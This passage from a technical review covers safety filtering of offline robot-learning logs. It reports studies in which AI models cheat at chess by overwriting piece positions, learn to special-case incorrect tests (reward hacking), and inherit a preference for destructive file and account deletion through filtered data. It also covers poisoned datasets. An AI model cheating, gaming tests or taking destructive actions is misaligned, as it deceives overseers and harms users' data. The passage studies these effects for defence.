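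The method sorted 99.6% of trajectories correctly on average across simulated robots and a real three-fingered one, while the figures for two standard methods were about 90% and 88%. On the real robot's lifting task, a policy cloned from the trajectories it selected scored 0.65, compared with 0.31 for one cloned from the whole log.

The test most relevant to safety used two expert policies that were about equally good at the task but behaved differently. It is relevant because a reckless policy can earn as much reward as a careful one. On a simulated humanoid, the method sorted 99.7% of these trajectories correctly, and its clone scored 0.85, compared with 0.34 for cloning the top tenth of trajectories by reward. Wang and colleagues note that a reward filter works well only when the experts are clearly better than the other policies, their share of the log is known and the rewards have little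 noise.

The method assumes that one policy controls a whole episode, so it would have trouble with a log in which a human takes over from the robot halfway. It also works less well on transitions that aren't grouped into episodes. One could also start from examples of a known bad policy and delete all similar records, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

*Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* (2024), from the same group, removes the need for known examples. It averages the actions in each trajectory into one vector, and vectors from the same policy tend to lie close together. The method takes a dense cluster of these vectors as its starting examples, trains a similar classifier, removes every trajectory that matches, and repeats the process on the rest. This also estimates how many policies produced the data.

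On ten tasks, most with six policies of varying skill, the groups matched the true sources with an average score of 0.987, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the policies acted partly at random, so the approach does not require deterministic policies. Policies trained on one source's data usually did better than policies trained on the full mixture, despite having far fewer examples.

### When source filters go wrong

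A source filter can work well even with a fair number of sorting errors. Suppose a classifier puts 10% of each policy's trips in the wrong group. The group labelled careful then has 450 careful trips and 50 hasty ones, so a clone trained on it would take the shortcut on 10% of its trips and fall on 1%, much less than the 4.74% from an outcome filter with perfect labels. Deleting the five or so falls in the group would lower the rate only to about 0.9%.

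But even perfect sorting discards useful data when a policy is unsafe on average and still has good episodes to copy. If a log came only from the robot that sometimes takes a wrong turn at one of its ten junctions, a source filter would leave nothing to train on. Yet a clone of that robot's safe trips would never fall, because those trips were safe through good choices rather than luck.

Removing an unsafe policy's records may also remove the log's only examples of a skill. A robot that is reckless near stairs may be the only one that ever opened a door. A source filter also keeps every episode from a policy that is safe on average, including the occasional one that exceeds the safety limit, but running an outcome filter afterwards can remove those episodes.

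None of the sorting experiments described so far measured safety costs, and DSRL's datasets don't identify the policies that produced them. The case for source filtering as a safety measure therefore rests on calculations like these and on good evidence that sorting is often possible.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

The hasty policy's bad habit is visible in its 450 uneventful trips, because the robot goes past the stairs. Work on language models has raised the possibility that filtered records can also pass on a tendency that isn't visible in any of them.

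Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers. They then train a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers and ask it for its favourite animal. Students often name the teacher's favourite.

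When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. They had trained the students with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The effect faded when the add-on was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Without the standard instruction that opened every training example, the best student's share fell to 12.9%.

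Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let the student's weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step of size $\eta$ that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

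$$\Delta^{\top}\!\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

So the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to $\Delta$, and the argument no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the initial weights matter. They used versions of the small language model Pythia that differ in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much.

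| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer does not require shared weights, but it is usually far weaker without them. There were exceptions, including one student that shared no weights with its teacher and gained 61 points. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer between different models is also possible when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

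Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained a whole Pythia model without LoRA, so the effect isn't only an artifact of LoRA. They then replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. At least part of the signal can therefore lie in the proportions of the whole dataset, which a filter that checks one record at a time cannot detect. Rewording the records may not help either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing.

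### From favourite animals to unsafe actions

A preference for wolves is harmless, but two later experiments transferred unsafe behaviour. In one, reported in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat in a chess environment, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They then trained students built from the same base model on 100,000 number sequences that the teacher generated. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model before training and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that didn't cheat.

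These students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each step, which is more information than a log would contain. The extra information can make a large difference. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had a teacher learn an arbitrary mathematical function and then write unrelated text. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function, while those trained on just its chosen words learned only the format of the answers. For counting letters, a simpler skill, the chosen words were enough to raise accuracy from 27% to 44%, and to 60% with a different LoRA setting.

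*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* is the closest test to filtering a bad policy's log. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it do 400 harmless tasks, such as listing directories. A filter dropped every record that mentioned deletion or a similar action, which removed between 39% and 84% of the records, depending on the training run. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the tools actually worked, 33.9% of episodes ended with something permanently destroyed, against 6.4% for the original model.

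Rates varied widely across the three main training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. Some of the increase came from training on short plans of any kind, which Dang and colleagues separated out with a control trained on records from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. This general effect disappeared when agents could investigate before acting, but the deletion bias remained. The bias also passed between models of different sizes, raising the destructive rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, so identical starting weights can't fully explain it. The filter itself may be partly responsible, since it can leave a pattern across the remaining records that an auditor reading them one by one would miss.

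### Good outcomes with bad reasoning

A filter that checks only results can also leave a source's tendencies visible in the records it keeps. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test each. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the incorrect one. It did so 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked the resulting 146 examples partly by hand, and trained the model on them without the instruction.

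On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more often than before, although every solution it had trained on was honest. Cheating fell when the instruction was left in the training examples. The reasoning that came before the solutions probably explains the difference. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Without the instruction in the examples, the model learned to reason about the tests without being asked to.

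The same examples also made GPT-4o cheat more. They reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, but by less than the same examples with the instruction left in. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect wasn't purely subliminal, since it carried over to other models. They tested only one kind of task, and they didn't train a model on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

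### What carries over to a control policy

Every student in these experiments was a pretrained language model. A control policy trained from scratch starts with random weights, and its log may come from people, hand-written planners or a network with different starting weights, so the argument about shared weights doesn't apply. In the closest condition Tang and colleagues tested, the median gain was below one percentage point, even among the students that beat every control. The risk is probably lower still for a new control network, because those language models had all learned about animals in pretraining. A network with random weights starts with no link between how a robot drives along an empty corridor and what it does at the stairs.

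The risk is greater when a company trains each software release by fine-tuning the last one. If an earlier release produced the log, it shares most of its weights with the release being trained, as teacher and student did in the experiments with strong transfer. The same holds for robots whose policies all start from one large pretrained model. Nobody in these studies tested such a robot, but dropping all of a bad release's records would be a sensible precaution.

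The programming result has a more ordinary counterpart in control. A robot's log has no written reasoning, but it can omit the instructions the robot was given. Suppose supervisors told the robots to hurry on busy days, and the log doesn't record this. After an outcome filter removes the accidents, a policy cloned from the remaining data will learn hurried driving as normal. The log does record the robots' speeds, but the filter doesn't use them, so it keeps the hurried runs that ended safely.

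### When the bad source comes to light after training

Sometimes engineers discover a bad source only after they have trained a policy on its records. *Safe-RULE*, a method by Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026), tries to remove the influence of those records without retraining from scratch. In their tests, an attacker had added dangerous trajectories that made up 5% or 15% of a safe-learning dataset, and had set their recorded costs to zero and their rewards high. An outcome filter would keep all of them, so identifying them would require knowing their source or knowing about the tampering.

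The method works on learners that estimate the future reward and future cost of each action. On the clean records, training continues almost as normal. On the bad ones, the method pushes the reward estimate below a low reference value and the cost estimate above the budget, then pushes less once the estimates have passed those thresholds. This should make the policy less likely to choose the attacker's actions. In states from the bad records, a further rule steers the policy towards actions with a high estimated cost. This is meant to move the policy away from the poisoned behaviour, but it is harder to justify because it could be dangerous if the robot ever visits those states.

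In a test where a simulated car had to drive in circles within a boundary, its cost fell from 88.8 to 10.2 after unlearning and its reward rose slightly. In another test, a four-legged robot's cost fell from 74 to 10, but its reward also fell, from about 2,900 to 1,800. With one of the learning algorithms, unlearning took 5 to 9 minutes, while training again on the clean data took two to five hours. Ordinary further training on the clean data was slightly faster than unlearning but removed less of the damage.

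Unlearning, like filtering by source, requires a list of the bad records. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired policy may not match one trained only on clean data. The method also doesn't apply directly to a cloned policy, which has no reward or cost estimates to correct. For policies as small as those in the benchmarks, retraining without the bad source takes a few hours at most. Both remedies are much easier if whoever made the log recorded which policy produced each episode.

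## Can a policy trained only on safe records avoid danger?

A perfect safety filter would leave no examples of danger in the log. Two groups of researchers trained policies on logs without unsafe records and reached opposite conclusions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues argued that an ordinary offline learner can stay safe on such data without safety labels if it is pessimistic enough. Xue and colleagues found that behaviour cloning and five methods designed for safe learning nearly always failed when trained on only safe records.

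### Staying where the data are

Li and colleagues started from a puzzling result in a D4RL task where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. From a mediocre policy's log, they deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, and they replaced every reward with zero. They then trained a policy on this log with ATAC, a learner that rates policies by an unfavourable value estimate that still roughly fits the data. The trained robot stayed upright for an average of 999.7 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the policy that produced the log and 541 for a clone. ATAC did worse, at 840 steps, when trained with the same deletions but the true rewards.

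Their explanation is easiest to see in a small grid world with a key and some lava. Recordings ended as soon as the robot touched the lava, and the others ran to the end of the episode. A robot that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. When a recording breaks off, the data do not cover what would have happened next, so a pessimistic learner assigns the missing part the lowest possible value. It therefore gives its highest ratings to plans that the log covers all the way through, which in this grid lead to the key. The learner found the key even with wrong rewards, while a policy trained to imitate the recordings did not.

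Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, and they prove that a pessimistic learner behaves as if it had a constraint to stay within the data. A simplified version of the proof goes as follows. Let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 if the log never contains action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards, even if that function is very low elsewhere. One such function is

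$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, c_\mu(s,a),$$

which subtracts a large penalty $\lambda$ for every uncovered action. Let $N$ be the expected discounted number of uncovered actions that the learned policy takes. Suppose that some other policy never takes one, and that the learned policy scores at most $\epsilon$ below it. If recorded rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, leaving the data can gain at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ in reward, and it costs $\lambda N$. So

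$$\lambda N \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad (1-\gamma)N \le \frac{2 + (1-\gamma)\epsilon}{\lambda}.$$

The quantity $(1-\gamma)N$ is the share of steps outside the data, with early steps counting for more. If $\lambda$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is negligible, that share is at most 2%. More pessimism allows a larger $\lambda$, and more data makes $\epsilon$ smaller.

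If the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, then a learner that stays within them will, with high probability, visit only safe states (the paper's Corollary 2). The policies that produced the log needn't have been safe, because filtering can remove the unsafe states afterwards.

In principle, a learner can recognise infeasible states without labels, because deleting the unsafe records leaves some trajectories cut short. For example, of ten drivers who reached a point 45 metres from an obstacle, nine coasted and crashed, and one braked and stopped. With the crashes deleted, the nine coasting records end just short of the obstacle. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to the states where those records end, and planning passes that low value back to the decision at 45 metres. A behaviour-cloned policy doesn't plan, so it would coast nine times in ten.

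The argument relies on the recorded next states following their true probabilities. When luck affects the outcome, filtering by outcome can break that assumption. If the delivery robot's falls are deleted, the data still cover the shortcut well from start to finish, so a pessimistic learner rewarded for speed would take it every time. Keeping the step into the fall and deleting only what came after would help, because the learner would then have no data beyond the fallen state and would give it a low value.

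### The test with ATAC and PSPI

Li and colleagues tested the corollary on 16 DSRL datasets, which cover the button, circle, goal and push tasks for two simple robots, each at two levels of difficulty. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and a similar learner, PSPI, on the rest. They compared these with the best purpose-built method on each task, excluding cloning. Those methods were trained on the full dataset, and many were also given the budget.

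The figures below are cost ratios, with the easier version of each task first. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a total cost of 34.29, the harmonic mean of DSRL's three budgets of 20, 40 and 80. Dividing a total cost by this mean gives the same result as dividing it by each budget and averaging the three ratios.

| Robot and task | ATAC, costly steps deleted | PSPI, costly steps deleted | Best comparison method, full data |
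|---|---|---|---|
| Point, button | 0.82 / 0.89 | 1.04 / 1.29 | 1.35 / 1.51 |
| Point, circle | 2.79 / 4.45 | 2.39 / 2.84 | 0.69 / 1.05 |
| Point, goal | 0.94 / 2.30 | 0.90 / 2.55 | 0.98 / 1.31 |
| Point, push | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.99 |
| Car, button | 1.25 / 1.22 | 1.11 / 1.04 | 1.60 / 1.58 |
| Car, circle | 5.51 / 5.96 | 5.92 / 5.99 | 1.73 / 2.53 |
| Car, goal | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 1.05 | 0.78 / 0.91 |
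| Car, push | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.40 / 1.07 |

ATAC stayed within the limit on nine tasks, PSPI on six and the comparison methods on seven. Average reward was 0.31 for ATAC, 0.30 for PSPI and 0.37 for the comparison methods. These results are respectable, since ATAC and PSPI received no information about safety except through the filtering of their training data.

If the policy visited only safe states, as the corollary predicts, its cost should be near zero, but even the lowest ratio in the ATAC column, 0.51, is a cost of about 17 per episode. Li and colleagues also trained each learner with four settings of the parameter that controls pessimism and measured how each performed. They reported the setting with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none did. For ATAC, the chosen values differed between tasks by a factor of up to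 1,000. Someone who has only a log can't choose a setting this way without running unproven policies.

ATAC did worst on the circle tasks, where the robot earns reward for driving along a circle but crossing a boundary on the left or right is unsafe. The other methods did much better but still struggled, so Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets. Haroon and Fleming's policy, cloned from whole safe trajectories, had an average cost of 5 on the easier point-robot circle and 44 on the harder one, while ATAC's costs work out at 96 and 153. The full datasets therefore do contain behaviour that is safe to copy, at least on the easier task. Deleting only the steps beyond the boundary leaves many arcs that lead towards it, and a network that has learned to follow those arcs probably continues across it.

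### When every record looks equally safe

Methods for offline safe learning are usually designed for data that includes some violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (November 2026) still defined its problem with a dataset that contains both safe and unsafe trajectories. Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 DSRL datasets, trained several methods on the rest, and counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10. Twelve of the datasets covered the same button, goal and push tasks that Li and colleagues had used, and the other five covered running tasks with a speed limit.

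Cloning met that limit on none of the 17 tasks, with an average cost of 4.44 times the limit. FISOR, one of the strongest existing methods, also met it on none, and its average was 10.70 times the limit. FISOR first estimates which states are feasible. In feasible states it then looks for reward, and in infeasible ones it tries to keep violations low. It estimates feasibility with an update of the form

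$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V(s')\},$$

where $h(s)$ is $+1$ for a violation and $-1$ otherwise. In a log without violations, $h$ is $-1$ in every record. Setting $Q$ and $V$ to $-1$ everywhere then satisfies the equation exactly, so every logged state gets the score for perfect safety. That includes the last record of a car half a metre from an obstacle at 45 kilometres per hour. FISOR therefore treats the whole log as feasible and goes after reward.

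This explains how a method designed for safety can do worse than plain cloning. A clone copies the cautious records as often as they occur, whereas FISOR favours the actions that earned the most reward. On the HalfCheetah running task, FISOR's reward was slightly higher than the best in the log, and its cost was 161, compared with 43 for the clone.

### Putting violations back by simulation

Xue and colleagues' remedy, PROCO, uses a learned simulator to generate the violations missing from the safe log. They train seven networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keep the five most accurate. Occasionally during training, they draw 50,000 logged states, let the current policy choose an action in each, add a little random noise, and predict one step ahead. They repeat this ten times. A cost function written by a language model then checks the predicted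 states. If any of the five networks predicts an unsafe state, the step counts as a violation.

The method keeps only the simulated steps that involve a violation and uses them solely to estimate feasibility. The reward estimates and the final policy still learn from logged actions, so simulator errors can't make a manoeuvre falsely appear to earn a high reward.

One simulated step is enough to start the process. In the braking example, suppose a filter has deleted the crash, and the record now ends with the car 0.6 metres from the obstacle and moving at 12.5 metres per second. Even under full braking, the car would travel another 5.6 metres in the next half second. The simulator marks that step as a violation, and the ordinary backward calculation then carries the warning back to earlier logged states.

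The table shows how PROCO changed the cost and reward of three methods on the 17 tasks. Cost is divided by the limit of 10, and reward is scaled using the lowest and highest totals in the data.

| Method | Tasks within limit | Cost | Reward | Tasks within limit, with PROCO | Cost, with PROCO | Reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
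| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

FISOR greatly improves safety, but its reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on average and was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks. A robot with a reward near zero is about as useful as the least successful one in the log, and some of these policies probably avoid danger mainly by doing very little. Results were better on the running tasks, where the Ant's cost fell from 105 to zero while it kept about half of its reward.

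Much of the improvement came without any simulation. When Xue and colleagues used the cautious cost function only to relabel the logged states, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to 1.27 times the limit. The logs already contained states close to danger, but before relabelling nothing distinguished them from the others. Adding simulated violations lowered the average cost to 0.60 times the limit and raised the number of tasks within the limit from 7 to 15.

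Simulating five steps ahead instead of one raised the average cost to 4.41 times the limit. The running robots stayed within the limit, and all the violations were in the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict. Xue and colleagues also gave the simulated data to three methods that limit average cost instead of classifying states as feasible or infeasible. All three became safer, but none met the limit on more than four tasks.

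### Why the two experiments disagree

The two groups used very different cost limits to define safety, 10 and 34.29. On the 12 tasks they share, ATAC's average cost was 36 per episode, compared with 42 for Xue and colleagues' clone and 118 for FISOR. Under the limit of 10, none of the ATAC or PSPI policies would have counted as safe. Under the limit of 34.29, ATAC passed on nine of the 12 tasks, while the clone would have passed on five and FISOR on one. So the gap between ATAC and the clone is much smaller than it looks from "nine of sixteen" and "none of seventeen", but FISOR did badly under both limits.

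Another possible reason is how each group filtered the data. Li and colleagues deleted single transitions. Xue and colleagues report removing all unsafe data, but neither their main text nor their appendix on the tasks specifies whether they removed steps or whole trajectories. The table may help show which they did. It compares their average costs per episode with those of Li and colleagues and of Haroon and Fleming, on eight tasks that all three used.

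| Task | Clone of everything (Haroon and Fleming) | Clone of whole safe trajectories (Haroon and Fleming) | Clone of safe-only data (Xue and colleagues) | ATAC, costly steps deleted (Li and colleagues) | FISOR with PROCO (Xue and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 37 | 13 | 33 | 32 | 10 |
| PointGoal2 | 77 | 21 | 81 | 79 | 4 |
| CarGoal1 | 22 | 9 | 22 | 34 | 0 |
| CarGoal2 | 38 | 16 | 30 | 34 | 5 |
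| PointButton1 | 51 | 20 | 52 | 28 | 12 |
| PointButton2 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 31 | 28 |
| CarButton1 | 43 | 22 | 33 | 43 | 6 |
| CarButton2 | 45 | 22 | 46 | 42 | 10 |
| Average | 48 | 20 | 45 | 40 | 9 |

Cloning the safe-only data gave almost the same costs as cloning all the data, and more than twice the costs of cloning whole safe trajectories. This would make sense if Xue and colleagues deleted single steps, because the careless driving around each violation would stay in the data. The 100 violations they kept for checking their cost functions were also single transitions, which is consistent with this explanation.

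The results on the goal-seeking tasks have another explanation. If Xue and colleagues kept only whole trajectories with zero cost, many of those could come from robots that avoided hazards only because they happened to start with a clear path. But luck matters little under a speed limit, and the pattern mostly holds there too. Their Ant clone had a cost of 115, against 6 for the clone of whole safe trajectories, and on HalfCheetah the costs were 43 and 3. Hopper is an exception, at 13 and 18. The evidence is circumstantial, since the groups used different training code. But if the reading is right, the zero out of 17 applies to deleting steps and doesn't count against filters that drop whole trajectories.

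The learners also differ in pessimism. Li and colleagues prove their theorem for ATAC, PSPI and several others, but not for cloning or for IQL, which learns values only from logged actions. FISOR and CAPS both learn values in the IQL style, so their failures don't contradict the theorem.

Li and colleagues had seen IQL fail on this kind of filtered data while some other offline learners did well. They deleted the falls from D4RL's logs of a two-legged walker but kept the true rewards. On the log that mixes medium and expert behaviour, IQL's score dropped from 111 to 28, and the score of CQL, another standard learner, dropped from 109 to about zero. ATAC's score rose from 106 to 109 and PSPI's from 110 to 112. Li and colleagues suggest that value learning becomes unstable when nothing marks the end of an episode.

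Conservative value estimates don't guarantee safety either. CCAC, which uses them, met Xue and colleagues' limit on only three tasks and had the highest average cost of the six methods in their main comparison, although a very bad result on one task accounts for much of that average. Neither group ran ATAC and FISOR on the same filtered data, which would directly test how much pessimism matters.

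Coverage probably explains less of the disagreement, because both groups started from the same benchmark, but it may explain why even ATAC fell so far short of the theorem. In the proof, a state-action pair is either in the data or not, whereas a neural network fills in small gaps by generalising from the data around them. DSRL's logs are deliberately varied, so after the deletion each hazard is a small gap with safe data on many sides. Li and colleagues found a related problem in D4RL's most varied logs, where a policy can stay within the data in many different ways. On those logs, their learners usually did worse with wrong rewards than with the true ones.

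### What the deleted records contained

Suppose a loading platform has a drop on its left side and ordinary floor on its right. The robot's filtered log has no records from either side, because the filter deleted every fall on the left and no robot went to the right. Nobody could tell from this log alone which side is dangerous. A pessimistic learner avoids both sides and gives up some useful space, while a learner that generalises freely may drive off the left edge.

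Restoring a few of the deleted records helps only somewhat. When Xue and colleagues restored a random 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 times the limit to about 7 times, and two other random samples gave nearly the same result. The 10% sample was nearly enough for two of the five running robots. HalfCheetah's cost fell from 161 to almost nothing, and the Ant's fell from 105 to between 9 and 16. A speed limit is a threshold on one number, so a small sample of violations can be enough to locate it, although the other three running robots improved less reliably. On the harder goal-seeking task for the point robot, where danger depends on where the hazards are, the cost was still above 100.

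With PROCO and 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was between 0.73 and 0.76 times the limit, slightly higher than with no unsafe data. As Xue and colleagues restored 20%, 50% and then all of the unsafe data, the reward stayed about the same and the cost rose moderately. They think the restored records also affected the part of training that imitates logged actions, so the policy learned some unsafe behaviour along with the information about danger. Without PROCO, FISOR remained clearly less safe until it had all the unsafe data. With all of it, using PROCO meant less reward but more safety.

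Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) saw a similar effect in *FOSP*, using a robot that navigates by camera images and learns partly inside its own simulator. When they varied the ratio of safe to unsafe data, mostly safe data produced an aggressive policy that earned high rewards but often broke the rules, while mostly unsafe data produced one that was too cautious to explore. They attribute this to the simulator, which predicted costs badly because it had learned them from the same unbalanced data. PROCO avoids this particular problem because its costs come from a written rule. A simulator that learns costs from the log needs the log to include some violations.

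## How much data is it worth giving up for purity?

A stricter filter lets fewer unsafe trajectories through, but it also throws out more safe ones. That leaves the policy fewer examples to learn from, so the purest dataset doesn't always produce the safest policy.

### Contamination and estimation error

A clone can learn unsafe behaviour from unsafe trajectories left in the selection (contamination). It can also be unsafe because of estimation error, which makes it copy even safe behaviour badly. This error grows as the selection gets smaller or covers fewer situations.

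Haroon and Fleming give a standard bound from imitation learning that separates the two. Let $\pi_S$ be the policy behind the selected trajectories and $\pi$ the clone trained on them. If an episode lasts $H$ steps and no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the clone's expected cost is at most

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; J_c(\pi_S) + 2H^2 c_{\max}\,\epsilon .$$

Contamination raises $J_c(\pi_S)$, which is close to the average cost of the selected trajectories. The cloning error $\epsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two policies' choices, roughly the share of steps on which the clone would act differently.

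This bound grows with the square of the episode length, like Levine and colleagues' bound on a clone's mistakes, and is far too loose to use for prediction. With 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, it guarantees no more than 10 units of extra cost only if the clone differs from the behaviour it copies on at most five steps in a million. But it shows why purer data can't make up for a clone that copies badly.

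$\epsilon$ grows as a filter removes data. If a state appears $n$ times in the selection and the recorded policy chooses some action there with probability $p$, the estimate of $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.5$, that is 5 percentage points with 100 visits and 10 points with 25, so deleting three quarters of the data doubles the error. Losing every visit to a state is worse. If every logged trip through the kitchen broke a rule, the filtered log has no examples of how to act there, so the data doesn't determine what the clone will do in the kitchen.

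### A log of 1,000 trajectories

Suppose 600 of 1,000 trajectories are safe. A loose filter that keeps 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones leaves $540 + 40 = 580$, with a purity (the share that is truly safe) of 93.1%. A stricter filter that keeps 60% of the safe ones and 2% of the unsafe ones leaves $360 + 8 = 368$, with a purity of 97.8%.

Most of the benefit comes from the loose filter, which removes 360 unsafe trajectories and gives up 60 safe ones. The strict filter removes only 32 more unsafe trajectories and gives up another 180 safe ones, more than five for each additional unsafe one removed.

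Now suppose only 100 of the 1,000 are safe. The loose filter keeps 90 safe and 90 unsafe trajectories, so its purity is 50%, although the filter itself is exactly as accurate as before. The odds make the reason clear:

$$\frac{\text{safe kept}}{\text{unsafe kept}} = \frac{\text{safe in the log}}{\text{unsafe in the log}} \times \frac{\text{share of safe kept}}{\text{share of unsafe kept}} .$$

The loose filter multiplies the odds by 9 and the strict one by 30, whatever the log contains. To reach 93.1% purity in the second log, a filter would have to multiply them by about 120.

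Which selection gives the safer policy depends on how much the cloning error grows when there is less data. The table uses invented numbers. Safe trajectories have an average cost of 5 and unsafe ones 60, and cloning error adds $200/\sqrt{n}$ to the cost when $n$ trajectories remain.

| Safe trajectories in the log | Filter | Kept | Purity | Average cost of kept trajectories | Added by cloning error | Policy's cost |
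|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | none | 1,000 | 60% | 27.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 600 | loose | 580 | 93.1% | 8.8 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| 600 | strict | 368 | 97.8% | 6.2 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| 100 | none | 1,000 | 10% | 54.5 | 6.3 | 60.8 |
| 100 | loose | 180 | 50% | 32.5 | 14.9 | 47.4 |
| 100 | strict | 78 | 76.9% | 17.7 | 22.6 | 40.3 |

In the log with 600 safe trajectories, the two filters are nearly tied. If the cloning error added $300/\sqrt{n}$ instead, the loose filter would be slightly better, at 21.3 versus 21.8. In the log with 100, the strict filter is clearly better, but the policy is still far over a budget of 25. With so few safe trajectories, even a perfect filter would only just meet that budget. So strictness helps most when safe data is scarce, even though there is less of it to give up.

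### Same size, different trajectories

In the DSRL benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues thinned the datasets with a density filter. Most methods produced policies with lower safety costs when trained on more data. Two value-learning methods, BCQ-Lag and CPQ, were sensitive to dataset size, while the constrained decision transformer (CDT) still worked well with sparse data. The test probably understates how much a safety filter can reduce coverage, because the density filter mostly preserves the spread of behaviour, while a safety filter removes one kind entirely.

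Haroon and Fleming's controls come closer to separating the effect of dataset size from that of purity. For each of their 15 main tasks, they counted the truly safe trajectories, then ran behaviour cloning on the same number of trajectories chosen in other ways. The figures below are raw costs averaged over the 15 tasks, which have cost budgets of 20 or 25.

| Trajectories cloned | Average cost | Tasks within budget |
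|---|---|---|
| All of them | 81 | 2 |
| Random selection | 84 | 1 |
| Highest reward | 111 | 0 |
| Lowest reward | 48 | 8 |
| Truly safe | 18 | 12 |

A random selection has about the same purity as the full dataset, so the difference between the top two rows is almost purely an effect of size. It is tiny. Cost rose on seven tasks and fell on eight, although on some tasks the random selection was only about a tenth of the data. Replacing the random trajectories with safe ones, at the same size, cut the average from 84 to 18. On these benchmarks, then, purity mattered far more than quantity. (The policies trained on all the data came from a single run per task, against five for the others, so small differences on any one task mean little.)

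Selecting by reward did worse than selecting at random on 12 of the 15 tasks. In all of these datasets, trajectories with higher rewards tend to have higher costs, so a filter built to find good performance concentrates the dangerous behaviour.

On HalfCheetah, the selected lowest-reward trajectories had an average cost of 40, compared with 115 for the whole dataset, yet the policy cloned from them had a cost of 109. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to incoherence: a robot can score badly in many unrelated ways, and a policy cloned from all of them reproduces none. A selection can therefore have much lower costs than the log and still produce a policy that is no safer.

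### Walker2d, Swimmer and Hopper

Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a speed limit, is the only task where shrinking the data turned a safe clone into an unsafe one. Cloning all 2,729 trajectories gave a cost of 10, within the limit of 20, while cloning a random selection of them gave 73. Cloning a selection of the same size containing only truly safe trajectories gave 5, so purity more than made up for the lost data.

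Another learner, contrastive preference learning (CPL), did worse after filtering. CPL trains a policy directly on comparisons between clips, without first estimating values. On the full Walker2d dataset its cost was 17, already near the limit. When Haroon and Fleming trained it on a filtered selection about a fifth the size of the dataset, in which 14% of the trajectories were unsafe, its cost rose to 51. CDT had a cost of 3 on the same selection, and plain cloning had a cost of 2 with the same filter.

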